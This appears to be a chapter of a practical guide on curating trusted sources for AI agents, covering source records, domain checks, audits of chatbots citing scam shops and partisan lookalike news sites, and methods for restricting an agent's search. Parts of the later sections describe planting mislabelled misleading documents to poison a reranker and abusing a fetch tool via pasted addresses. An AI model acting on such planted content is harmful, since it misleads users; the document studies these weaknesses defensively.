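The split decision on the news site depends on the unit of selection, the level at which the selector gives approval: a publisher, a domain, a section of a site or a single document. Einarsson and colleagues found a real example in Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site. In a national survey, 61% of the public rated it politically independent, yet the reviewers flagged its pages eight times. Some flags were for news articles irrelevant to the question. Every flag for untrustworthiness was for an opinion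 piece sent in by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes in a section clearly separate from its newsroom's work.

Refusing Vísir's whole domain would exclude a source that supplied about 9% of the model's citations when the researchers reran their questions, but admitting all of it would let in the opinion pieces. Approving only the news section avoids both problems, provided software can tell the sections apart. Some sites list opinion pieces on a separate page but use the same URL format for every article, so a rule based on URLs won't work there. There were also only eight flags, and a different set of questions might have exposed problems in the newsroom's articles too.

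The reviewers objected to other sites far more often, flagging 27% of the citations to a broadcaster with a declared anti-EU stance and more than half of those to one tabloid-style site. They flagged nothing on some pages from these sites, but a selector would do better to refuse each domain by default and approve the occasional document from it.

The smaller the unit a selector approves, the more work selection takes. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 4,000 World Bank reports in AVA, the research assistant for development policy, would take 1,000 hours, whereas approving the Bank as a publisher takes one decision. Written rules can reduce the work. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for doctors treating long COVID, the lasting illness that follows some COVID infections. For one part of its collection, the team searches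 each month for new treatment trials and admits only peer-reviewed randomised trials with at least 25 participants in each arm. AI helps with the screening, and clinicians make the final decisions. The team has admitted 74 papers this way so far.

A reasonable rule is to approve the largest unit in which the same people apply the same editorial standards, which at Vísir is the newsroom.

### Borrowing someone else's list

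A team without specialists in every subject can start from a list that another organisation keeps. MEDLINE's journal list is one of the most selective. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE Journal Selection Statistics*, 728 of the 5,547 journals evaluated (about 13%) passed the quality review between the 2012 and 2025 fiscal years. In 2025, while the library was changing its process, 11 of 145 passed.

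The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) indexes journals that anyone can read for free. Its *Annual Highlights* (2025) reports that DOAJ accepted 22.9% of 8,298 applications in 2024. The following year it approved about a quarter of nearly 9,000 applications, according to UkrINTEI's *DOAJ*, a Ukrainian summary of the directory's next annual report. A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a list is accurate, because the rate also depends on who applies.

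An operator who relies on another organization's selection of sources can easily get less screening than expected. Most people reach MEDLINE through the search service PubMed, which also includes articles from journals that never passed MEDLINE's review. Adding PubMed's address to an allowlist therefore admits those articles too.

Every list contains some sources that should have been refused. Physics World reports that computer scientist Daniel Acuña and colleagues trained an AI tool to recognise questionable journals, using 12,869 journals listed in DOAJ and 2,536 that DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. That is about one removal for every five journals still listed. DOAJ had once listed all the removed journals, so in each case either its reviewers missed the problem or the journal got worse later. Acuña told The Scientist, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for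 the First Time*, that DOAJ's reviews are the best in quality but can't be done very quickly. The tool may be quicker, but it was trained on DOAJ's decisions and could repeat any mistakes in them.

A journal's removal from an index doesn't always mean that the journal is bad. In 2016 DOAJ dropped about 3,300 journals because they had failed to reapply, according to Editage's *DOAJ delists about 3,300 journals for failing to reapply*. Sometimes the reason is unknown. Clarivate removed the very large medical journal Cureus from its citation index, Web of Science, saying only that it removes journals that no longer meet its 24 quality criteria. *Scientific research journals and publishers*, a forum thread about the removal, links to a blog post that criticises Clarivate for not publishing its reasons. An operator whose agent uses Cureus can't tell from the removal which articles to worry about.

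Lists also leave out good sources. *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* found that only 9.32% of 418 open-access African journals were listed in DOAJ. Many of the rest may never have applied, but an agent for African clinicians that accepted only DOAJ journals would exclude about nine-tenths of the 418.

An operator should also find out who pays for a list. Around 2020, publishers provided 40% of the donations that fund DOAJ and the public sector provided the rest, according to *Open access publishers*. That gives DOAJ some reason to keep publishers happy, although it rejects about three-quarters of applications. In 2024, its quality team spent 837 hours on 473 investigations of suspicious journals, and 70% of these ended in an embargo of at least a year. The average of under two hours per investigation is a useful benchmark for an operator estimating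 how long its own checks will take.

The people who choose the sources on a list can change while the list keeps its name. Until 2025, a federal committee of fifteen scientists and medical librarians advised on which journals to include in MEDLINE. The blog eagledawg (2025) compared the selection page before and after the change and found that consultants had replaced the committee. At least two consultants, usually a scientist and a medical librarian, now review each journal, and the National Library of Medicine makes the final decision. NLM Technical Bulletin's *Modernizing Journal Selection at the National Library of Medicine* (2025) presents the review of the process as a way to improve transparency and efficiency. The new process may select equally good journals, but an operator relying on the committee's judgement would want to know that it had been replaced.

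For sources other than academic journals, the best-known free list is probably English Wikipedia's, where editors record their verdicts on sources they have repeatedly argued about. Usefully, the list sometimes rates parts of a publisher separately, such as Forbes, whose staff articles it treats as generally reliable and whose outside contributors' articles it treats as generally unreliable. The editors are judging whether a source is good enough to cite in an encyclopedia, so a newspaper they approve may still be a poor source for a drug dose. Most specialist sources aren't on the list because nobody has argued about them.

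Companies also sell ratings of news sites. A 2025 audit by one of them, NewsGuard, found that leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of sites in a third of the responses tested. Einarsson and colleagues cite the audit along with later research that attributes such citations more to a shortage of good pages about obscure questions than to deliberate poisoning. NewsGuard has a commercial reason to emphasise bad sites, because its ratings can help screen out bad pages but can't supply missing good ones.

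The Icelandic team also used a borrowed list: its web search instructions recommended domains that a fact-checking project on the referendum had rated highly. The model cited the project's own site more than any other source, and reviewers flagged 10% of those 84 citations. The project compiles its material with help from a language model and had also supplied the passages behind the test questions, so Einarsson and colleagues warn that the project's biases could have affected the whole system.

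A borrowed list is safest to use as evidence for the authority score. Listed sources still have to meet the other requirements, and a good source can be admitted without being on the list.

### What better selection does to answers

Surprisingly few experiments have tested whether careful selection improves an AI system's answers. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, came closest with Guide-RAG, a system that answers doctors' questions about long COVID. The disease has more than 200 reported symptoms and no standard diagnostic marker, and its clinical guidance rests largely on experts' consensus. The researchers gave the model GPT-4o six different kinds of access to sources:

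- none
- one clinical guideline
- the guideline and three systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies
- 110 works that the guideline cites
- PubMed
- a web search limited to peer-reviewed publications

A long COVID specialist wrote 20 questions, and GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs for faithfulness (whether the retrieved passages support the answer), relevance and comprehensiveness. The set containing the guideline and three reviews won between 57.5% and 65% of its overall comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. Although it had only four documents, it also won 60% of comparisons on comprehensiveness against both PubMed and the 110 cited works. PubMed was very slightly ahead on relevance. The overall comparisons left out web search and the model without sources because neither provided retrieved passages for GPT-4o to check.

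These margins are small for 20 questions. If two systems were equally good and never tied, a given one would still win at least 13 of 20 comparisons (65%) about 13% of the time. The systems also searched PubMed and the smaller collections by different methods, so the choice of sources may not explain the whole difference. An answer that correctly repeats a bad article also gets full marks for faithfulness, even if it is inaccurate.

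A clinical example about autonomic dysfunction, a disturbance of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, is more persuasive than the percentages. The PubMed system recommended exercise training based on a review article that had extrapolated from other diseases. Long COVID experts warn against this because standard exercise programmes can make patients worse. The system with the 110 cited works attributed the problem to the vagus nerve alone and suggested a poorly researched nerve block. With the guideline and three reviews, the model described the problem as part of a wider illness and advised that any activity must be carefully tailored to the patient. The example shows that a published article can pass a check on its journal and still lead to bad advice, but DiGiacomo and colleagues picked it themselves, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

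The guideline alone also beat the works it cites in 57.5% of overall comparisons. This is compatible with the Icelandic reviewers' objection to answers that relied on a secondary report when the original was available. A news story about a treaty usually just repeats part of it, while a good medical guideline is based on a comparison of many studies. So a selector should prefer the original to a report that merely repeats it, and a careful synthesis to any single study.

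Four documents can't cover new research as it appears, so some of the same researchers built the later assistant. Wu and colleagues gave each kind of source its own role. Eight guidance documents frame every answer, PubMed supplies recent findings, a registry lists the trials under way, and the 74 trial papers come with ratings of how certain their evidence is. On 50 questions, GPT-4o gave the assistant an average of 4.31 out of 5, against 4.27 for the medical AI platform OpenEvidence, which is effectively a tie. Wu and colleagues didn't test the assistant with its sources pooled, so we don't know whether separating them helps.

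It is still a sensible idea, and needs only one more line on the scoring sheet, stating what a source can be used to support. A trial registry can show that researchers are testing a drug, but not that the drug works. Vísir's opinion pages could support an answer about what campaigners argue.

AVA's developers chose a single publisher. Their main lesson about selection is to start with a narrow, high-quality collection and expand it without lowering the standard of evidence for an answer. Karnatak and colleagues also found that users trusted AVA largely because they already trusted the World Bank. In a survey of 118 users, 82% agreed that AVA's insights were accurate and trustworthy, but this measures users' confidence, not whether the insights were accurate.

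Relying on one publisher also weakens one of AVA's safeguards. Before AVA answers, a second model checks what share of the claims the documents directly support and how well independent sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA declines to answer. But World Bank reports may share data, methods and institutional views, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated publishers.

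The developers also ran a randomised comparison, giving some applicants access to AVA and making others wait. Among the 289 people who answered a follow-up survey, those with access did not report that AI saved them more time than those waiting did. Most of those waiting were using other AI tools, so the comparison was largely between AVA and its competitors. The survey went out on 21 July 2025 and asked about the previous week, but the Bank had enlarged AVA's collection only on 9 July. Anyone who had given up on the smaller version still counted as having access to the larger one.

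## Recording who is behind each source

A source's authority score rates its publisher, so it doesn't apply if the page the agent retrieves comes from someone else. An impostor can copy a publisher's name and design in an afternoon. Honest publishers also cause confusion when they change their names, merge or close. Librarians have the same problem identifying authors and organisations, and they use authority files to handle it.

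### How an authority record works

One person can appear under several names, even in a single book. The Library of Congress' *FAQ on the 670 (Source Data Found) Field in Name Authority Records*, written for libraries that contribute to a shared name file, gives the example of *La pasión de Octubre* (1996). The title page names the author as P.J. González Cuesta, the back flap has Pablo González Cuesta, born in Seville in 1969, and a large library database uses González Cuesta, Pablo Juan. A cataloguer picks one form as the preferred name and enters the others as variants, in the field that Library of Congress' *400* (2026) specifies. Each variant directs readers to the preferred form, so they can find all the author's books from any of the names.

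When an organisation changes its name, cataloguers link a record for the old name to one for the new. The Library's example is the College of Business at Arizona State University. Its record lists the university as the parent body, the College of Business Administration as the predecessor and the W.P. Carey School of Business as the successor, with 2003 as the end date. Four citations support these facts. One is to a dean's message announcing the new name, which a cataloguer read on the university's website on July 14, 2004.

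Each citation gives the title and date of the source the cataloguer consulted and, where needed, the exact place in that source and the information found there. FDLP, the American programme that distributes government publications to libraries, requires at least one citation in every record.

The Library of Congress has rules for this evidence that the maintainers of an allowlist could adopt unchanged. Cataloguers must copy the relevant facts into the record even if they also add a link, because the website may disappear. They normally leave old citations unchanged and add new ones. They can also list sources in which they looked and found nothing, which saves the next person from repeating the search. Noting that another catalogue already uses the same name doesn't help, since that catalogue may have no better evidence. Similarly, a site's presence on somebody else's allowlist doesn't prove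 who owns the site.

### When records merge or split

Maintaining such records by hand is slow, so libraries also use software to match them. The Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), run by the library organisation OCLC, combines name files from more than 50 sources. According to OCLC's *VIAF*, it merges all descriptions of one person or body into a cluster and keeps each region's preferred language, spelling and script.

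The software sometimes puts two people in one cluster. *Beyond VIAF* (Bianchini, Bargioni and Pellizzari di San Girolamo, 2021) gives the example of Herbert E. Abrams, a painter, and Herbert L. Abrams, a physician, who were both born in 1920. The software can also split one person across several clusters. The Roman rhetorician Iulius Rufinianus once had eight VIAF numbers, and Alaric I, king of the Visigoths, had ten.

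Bianchini and colleagues used Wikidata, an open database that volunteers edit, to see how common splits were. Of the 2,061,046 people there with a VIAF number, 23,408 had more than one, or about 1.1%. The paper prints 0.01%, apparently a fraction mistaken for a percentage. Some of these may be volunteers' mistakes, and volunteers must have missed other splits. VIAF usually joined split records within weeks of Wikidata listing them together, but it was slower to separate people it had wrongly merged.

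Duplicate or wrongly merged publisher records can let a bad source through an allowlist. If one publisher has two records, an operator may withdraw approval from one and leave the other in use. If a physician and a painter share a record, approving the physician also approves the painter. An operator who isn't sure whether two names belong to one body should keep separate records with a note linking them, because merging records later is easier than sorting out whose evidence is whose.

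Depending on someone else's numbers is risky as well. VIAF used to publish a monthly file of the numbers it had redirected or abandoned. In February 2020, nearly 15 million of the file's 24 million entries were for abandoned clusters, but a formatting error left those clusters unidentified. Bianchini and colleagues reported the error, and VIAF responded by dropping the information altogether. *VIAF Governance Concerns about the Refurbished VIAF Web and API Interfaces* (2025) describes critical errors that appeared when OCLC changed the service's interfaces in January 2025. An operator should therefore assign its own number to each publisher and store any outside identifiers beside it.

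### Identifiers, and the journals that steal them

ORCID is one of three outside identifiers that are useful for academic sources. It gives researchers a 16-digit number that stays the same when they change their name or employer. Researchers register themselves without proving their identity, so one person can have two numbers, and an impostor can open an account in someone else's name. Details added to the account by a university or publisher are better evidence than those the account holder entered.

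The Research Organization Registry (ROR) does the same for universities, hospitals, funders and other research bodies. Its records include alternative names and links to parent, predecessor and successor organisations. It generally leaves out individual departments. It also doesn't cover most newspapers and shops, so an operator needs the number from a company or charity register for those.

An eight-digit ISSN identifies a journal. The print and online versions usually have separate ISSNs, and a major change of title requires a new one. An ISSN doesn't indicate a journal's quality, and anyone can copy it onto another website.

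Journal hijackers set up a website under a real journal's title and ISSN, then charge researchers to publish there. Some register a domain similar to the journal's own, some buy the original domain after it expires, and others pick a journal that never had a website.

Hijacked journals have entered indexes that screen the journals they list. An operator who copies website links from such an index into an allowlist could therefore admit a site impersonating a journal that the index had accepted.

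A hijacked journal uses the title and ISSN of a real one, so the operator has to record which domains belong to the real journal and the evidence for that.

### What the source record should contain

The table adapts the library record to an allowlist. The hospital and its handbook are invented.

| Field | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred name | The name that every approval refers to | Northgate Dosing Handbook |
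| Other names | Abbreviations, translations, common misspellings | NDH |
| Owner | The legal body that controls the text, with its register number | Northgate Hospital Trust |
| Official domains | Domains the owner controls, and which parts of them the approval covers | northgate.example, handbook section only |
| Mirrors | Authorised copies, and how soon they receive changes | A university library's copy, updated monthly |
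| Predecessor and successor | Earlier and later names or owners, with dates | Eastfield Formulary until 2019; no successor |
| Funding | Who pays, and what they might want from the content | Hospital budget; a drug company paid for the chapter on insulin |
| Easily confused with | Unrelated bodies with similar names | Northgate Pharmacy, an online shop |
| Evidence | What the checker found, where, and on what date | Health ministry's hospital directory lists the domain; read November 3, 2026 |
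| Checked by | A named person, and the date of the next check | Head pharmacist; May 2027 |

Owner and funding need separate fields because the body that runs a site may not be the one paying for it. If the operator can't find out who pays, the record should contain "not established" and the date of the search, because a blank could mean that nobody looked.

The mirrors field matters because agents often find a copy before the original. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles over the originals. An authorised copy can be good, but it may lack corrections made to the original. The field also lets software count all the copies of a report as one source.

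One record covers everything a publisher issues, so a small team doesn't have to fill in ten fields for every page.

### From a web address to a decision

Suppose the pharmacists' agent finds a promising page of doses, and someone proposes adding it to the allowlist. The selector can start from the page's address and reach a decision in six steps.

1. Open the link and note every redirect. The final address is the one that needs approval. A redirect may be innocent, as when a renamed business school forwards visitors from its old site, but some websites forward visitors to any address that a stranger adds to the end of a link. A link that begins at an approved domain can therefore lead anywhere.

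2. Find the part of the address that somebody registered, reading the site's name from the right. `doses.northgate.example` is a subdomain of `northgate.example`, so the hospital controls it. `northgate.example.dose-help.example` begins with the hospital's name but belongs to whoever registered `dose-help.example`. On blogging and hosting services each subdomain may belong to a different customer, and the selector has to treat each as a separate source. Browser makers use a shared list of such services, the Public Suffix List, which software can consult.

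3. Compare the registered domain with the official domains on file, character by character. An impostor can swap two letters, add a word such as "hospital", or replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical. Software can expose that last trick by converting the domain to its plain-text encoding, which begins with "xn--" if it contains non-Latin letters. A near match should go to a person. Library habits are misleading here: a misspelt author's name should still lead to the right record, but one wrong letter in a domain can lead to a different owner.

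4. If the domain isn't on file, find out who owns it. The site's own "About" page gives a name to start from, but it proves nothing, because an impostor can copy it. Registration data often hides the owner's name, and the browser's padlock usually shows only that the connection is to that domain. The selector needs confirmation from outside the site, such as a link from the hospital's entry in an official directory.

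5. Search the file for that owner under all its names, past and present. This prevents a second record for a publisher the team has already approved or refused.

6. Make the decision. If the owner and section already have approval, the page is covered. If the owner is known but new, the source goes on to the scoring sheet. If the selector can't establish the owner, the source stays out until somebody can.

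The date of the check belongs in the record because a domain can change hands after approval.

Language models, like people, can mistake a lookalike site for the real one. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that resembled them.

### Shops that aren't the brand's

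In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy from 151 brands, whether those brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits or was an abandoned domain. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

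Those rates include answers that warned the shopper away from a risky site, but only 9% of the answers with a risky site did so. Another 57% recommended the site as a place to shop, and 34% mentioned it without comment. Risky sites turned up in about 9% of all 6,795 answers, so roughly one answer in twenty recommended one.

Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that the chatbots did worse on questions about regional shops and international delivery, with risky sites in 16% of answers. They sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. A record of official domains would settle such questions if it also showed when a brand had no regional site.

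Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured. It also used prepared questions, so its figures don't measure how many real shoppers lost money. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, so any single figure is a poor guide to how the chatbots perform now. A list of official domains would not catch everything Podqi counted, because some shops sell counterfeits under their own names without impersonating anyone.

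The successor field would have helped with Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. The company went into administration in January 2026 and the retailer Next absorbed it, leaving no official Russell & Bromley website. Scammers put up copies of the old site, and Futurism's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending Scam Products* reports that ChatGPT recommended them to people looking for the brand's bags. A record listing Next as the successor and no current domain would show that all these shops were fake. Without that field, an agent could mistake the newest copy for the brand's new site.

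### Campaigns that look like local newspapers

For its September 2026 audit, NewsGuard chose twelve partisan websites styled as local news, six on the left and six on the right, and asked seven chatbots election questions involving them. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer mentioned that a site it cited was partisan.

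The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, or 7 and 17 answers out of 24. With so few answers per chatbot, most of the differences between them could be chance. NewsGuard also built its questions around the sites it was looking for, so ordinary voters probably see those sites less often. Its own analysts wrote up the audit for Politico, and the company sells source ratings, including a browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. These limitations make it harder to trust the rates than the finding about missing ownership information, which 80 of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site left out.

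In at least one case the information was already public. The Alaska Independent registered its website on May 30, 2026. On August 7, seven weeks before the audit appeared, the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local newspaper, reported that American Independent Media was behind the site. The newspaper also traced The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A selector who found that report could have filled in the owner field for both sites and noted the similar names.

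Other sites have no identifiable owner. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional district cared about affordability. ChatGPT ranked Sean McCann, a Democrat, first for having the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as covering southwest Michigan, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It belongs to a group of 37 sites whose operators Huo could not identify. The campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement. The six steps exclude the Beacon regardless of what its articles contain.

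Refusing sites with no known owner will exclude some honest ones, such as a blog whose author has good reason to stay anonymous. An operator can admit those as exceptions if someone checks their contents against other sources. But if a site presents itself as a newspaper, a hidden owner is reason enough to be suspicious of it.

Someone who fills an allowlist from search results still has to look up who owns each source. When NPR and NewsGuard tested responses to foreign propaganda, chatbots did better overall than search results, but both linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

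An authority file identifies people and organizations without certifying that they are authorities or that what they say is right. Librarians make the same kind of record for a crank as for a Nobel laureate. The Ballot Brief, for example, is an election guide that one man controls and builds with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found the guide in 22% of ChatGPT's election answers and 75% of Copilot's. Even if its source record were complete and correct, a selector would still have to check what the guide tells voters. McCann may really have had the most detailed affordability plan in the race, but someone would have to read the other candidates' plans to find out.

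## Making the agent keep to the list

An approved list has no effect until the operator restricts the agent to it. The operator can ask the model to prefer the listed sources, rank those sources higher, have the search tool exclude all others, or remove web access and let the agent search only an index of approved documents. The table lists these methods from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What happens to an unlisted source | Cost in coverage | Labour |
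|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | The model can still find, read and cite it | None | A few minutes of writing |
| Weight in the ranking | It ranks lower but can still reach the model | Small | A reliability label for every source |
| Domain filter in the search tool | The tool should leave it out of the results | Everything outside the approved domains | Checking each domain, and keeping a list for each tool |
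| Closed index | The agent can't reach it | Everything that nobody has added | Obtaining, licensing and updating every document |

### A request in the prompt

The Icelandic service's web search relied on its prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The prompt listed 97 domains, from the EU's websites to Reuters, with an instruction to prefer them to blogs, opinion columns and unfamiliar outlets.

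To measure the effect, Einarsson and colleagues had the model answer the 287 test questions twice more, once with the full prompt and once without its instructions on choosing sources. With the list, 21% of 1,183 citations went to listed domains, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. The list nearly doubled the share, but about four in five citations still went elsewhere. These figures measure only how closely the model followed the list, since a page that isn't on it can still be a sound source.

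One likely reason for the weak effect is that the model only writes the queries and chooses among the results, while a search engine determines which results it gets. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations by models with web search, attributes 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between providers, and concludes that the choice of search system matters more than the choice of model. Providers may differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

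The test citations also differed unexpectedly from those of the deployed system. The deployed system had never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster, but in the test RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. Útvarp Saga, the outlet that reviewers flagged most often, had been a heavily used source in the deployed system but received only ten citations in each version of the test.

The model, questions and search plugin were the same throughout, and the prompt was nearly identical. But the test made the model return its citations in a structured list, whereas the deployed system wrote references at the end of ordinary text, and the runs were a few days apart. The team also traced redirected links to their final pages in the test, so part of the difference may come from how the team counted. Still, a seemingly cosmetic change to the output format may affect an agent's sources more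 than a list of 97 trusted domains does.

Einarsson and colleagues suggest adding the service's own archive to the list in the prompt, because reviewers noticed the model sometimes missed a better article there. That would take almost no effort but, judging by the team's own figures, might not help much. Searching the archive first would be more reliable.

A prompt can express conditions that a list of domains can't. The Icelandic prompt allowed Wikipedia only for orientation and political parties' websites only as evidence of a party's own position. Such instructions are worth keeping alongside a stronger method.

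### A weight in the ranking

An operator who controls the ranking can lower the position of weaker sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this by multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability weight

The weights were set by hand and range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The table applies them to an example in which a pharmacist asks whether two drugs interact. The similarity scores in the table are invented.

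| Document | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated post | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Blog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Government safety notice | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Peer-reviewed study | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

When the results are ranked by similarity alone, the AI-generated post comes first and the study last. With the weights, the safety notice comes first and the post last. But if somebody labels the post as peer-reviewed, its score rises to 0.86 and it returns to the top.

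Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. They ran ten questions and checked the top five results for each. Precision, the share of results that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72 (from 24 to 36 of the 50 results). A result counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy.

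The misleading documents were harder to remove. They took 16 of the 50 places without the weights and 14 with them, and on two questions their number went up. A weight can lower a document's rank but never excludes it, so a bad document still gets a place when too few better ones cover its subject.

Even this small improvement came under favourable conditions, because the metadata correctly labelled every misleading document as AI-generated or user-written. Someone who plants a misleading document would label it as a more trustworthy source. The operator should therefore take the label from its own source record and ignore any label that comes with the document.

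The weights also have to differ a lot. On four of the questions, precision rose only from 0.50 to 0.55 when the highest and lowest weights were 0.25 apart, but it reached 0.80 when they were 0.65 apart. With so few questions, these results are only exploratory.

Reliability weights are most useful for ranking sources already selected, for example to place a clinical guideline above a single study. Not everyone can use them, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to their web search tools describe domain filters but no weights.

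### A domain filter in the search tool

A filter applies the list in the search tool, so it doesn't rely on the model to follow the list. The table compares the controls described in two developer guides, OpenAI's *Web search* and Anthropic's *Server tools*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the allowed list | Up to 100 domains | No stated number, but a very long list can cause an error |
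| Subdomains | Included automatically | Included automatically |
| One section of a site | No such option described | Possible in search, but not when fetching a page |
| Allowed and blocked lists together | Yes, in OpenAI's own example | No, only one of them per request |
| Record of pages | Every address consulted, if the developer asks for it | Every search result, unless the developer turns this off |

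OpenAI's tool searches the live internet by default, but a developer can switch it to a cached mode that searches only saved pages. This gives some protection against recently altered pages, but the operator hasn't approved the saved copies. An older preview version of the tool ignores the cached setting and doesn't support filters. OpenAI's separate service for building agents applies no filter unless the developer supplies a list.

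The Icelandic list would have fitted within OpenAI's limit. Nineteen of its 97 entries are `europa.eu` and its subdomains, which a single entry would cover. But the list included neither RÚV nor Vísir, so a filter would have excluded both, although together they received 157 of the 1,183 citations in the test with the list. A filter would probably also have made the entry for `doi.org` useless, because that site only forwards readers to publishers' pages. Nobody has tested how many of the questions the model could still have answered. The operator should look for missing sources before turning a list in a prompt into a filter, because an omission that hardly matters in the prompt can then remove a country's main newsroom.

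Many agents can also reach the web by more than one route, and each route needs its own limit. Anthropic's ready-made agent tools include web search, web fetch (which opens a given page) and a shell for running commands. According to Anthropic's *Tools*, all three are on by default, and the developer sets the domain lists for search and fetch separately. Some Anthropic apps have a list of allowed hosts that applies to web fetch and shell commands but not to web search.

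These differences can let the agent reach pages the operator hasn't approved. Suppose the operator has approved only the handbook section of the invented hospital site. The entry `northgate.example/handbook` works in Anthropic's search tool, but the fetch tool matches only whole domains, so it blocks every handbook page. Changing the fetch tool's entry to `northgate.example` restores access to the handbook but also allows the rest of the site. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool can open addresses found on pages it has already fetched, so the agent could then follow a link from the handbook to the hospital's unedited patient forum.

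The fetch tool also accepts any address in a user's message. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, points out that applications often paste outside text into those messages. He calls the list of allowed domains a much stronger safeguard than the tool's own rule. Willison was writing about attackers who extract private data, but the same weakness lets in unapproved sources.

Anthropic lets an organisation set a list of allowed sources for all its developers, who can narrow the list in their own requests but can't add to it. This is a technical version of the library rule that only named people may admit a source.

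The filter may not always work. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared in the log of consulted pages in 13 of 213 test cases. The number varied from 5 to 65 between runs. Someone who replied could not reproduce the problem, and the developer didn't see it again in two or three later runs. The report is unconfirmed and concerns blocked domains, not allowed ones, but an operator can easily check for the same fault.

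If a search finds nothing on the approved domains, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list, and the model may then answer from memory. The prompt should tell the model to decline to answer when this happens. OpenAI lets developers require a search before an answer, but that search can still find nothing.

### A closed index

A closed index, such as the Icelandic archive, is the only one of the four methods that lets somebody approve the exact text the agent will read. On an approved domain, false text can appear after the approval. But a closed index covers less and takes a great deal of work. The Icelandic archive failed to address about half the test questions, and 87 contributors wrote its 742 articles, about 670 of which the system uses. An operator who collects other people's documents doesn't have to write them, but does have to get permission to copy them and replace each one when its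 publisher revises it.

A closed index can make good sources easier to find because they no longer compete with the whole web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Two GPT models with web search linked to PolitiFact's original article in only 44% to 59% of their answers, though they may have retrieved it more often than they cited it. A search of a closed index can also miss the right document, but the operator can at least make sure the index contains it.

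One agent can use several methods. The pharmacists' agent could look up doses only in a closed index, search for medicine shortages through a domain filter, and follow prompt instructions about which claims each source can support.

### The acceptance test

The operator should test whichever method they choose before users depend on it. The test should include 50 questions whose best answer is on an unlisted page. For the pharmacists' agent, one might be how much a particular online shop charges for ibuprofen. A few should be requests to summarize an unlisted page, with its address included, to test the fetch tool. The test also needs 20 questions that the approved sources can answer, because otherwise an agent that declines everything would pass. The operator should run each question three times, since the results can vary.

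Software can then compare every address in the log with the list and count the off-list pages the agent consulted and those it cited. Checking only citations would miss some pages, because an agent can use a page without citing it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that some claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek rested on search results that the answers never cited.

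Logs can also be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that many links in GPT-4o's answers were missing from its log, which suggests that the log left out some of the pages the model had visited. The software should therefore also flag any cited page that is missing from the log. The next table shows how to interpret the results for the 50 off-list questions.

| Log | Answer | Likely explanation |
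|---|---|---|
| No off-list pages | Abstains | The restriction works |
| No off-list pages | Answers without a source | The model used its memory |
| No off-list pages | Cites an off-list page | The log is incomplete, or the model supplied the address from memory |
| Off-list pages | Cites only approved pages | The restriction failed, and the citations hide it |
| Off-list pages | Cites them | The restriction failed visibly |

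An agent with a domain filter or a closed index should consult no off-list pages. That standard is unrealistic for an agent guided only by a prompt or a weight, so the operator should decide on an acceptable rate before running the test. If a filter leaked in about 6% of cases, as the forum developer reported, a single run of 50 questions would have a 96% chance of exposing the problem. If it leaked in 1% of cases, a run of that size would miss the problem about 60% of the time.

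An operator can afford to run the automatic count far more often than the human review. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, so running 70 questions three times, with three searches per question each time, would cost about $6 plus the cost of processing the text. People still have to read the answers to see whether the agent abstained when it should have. At the Icelandic reviewers' rate of about €10 per answer, checking one run of 70 would cost around €730.

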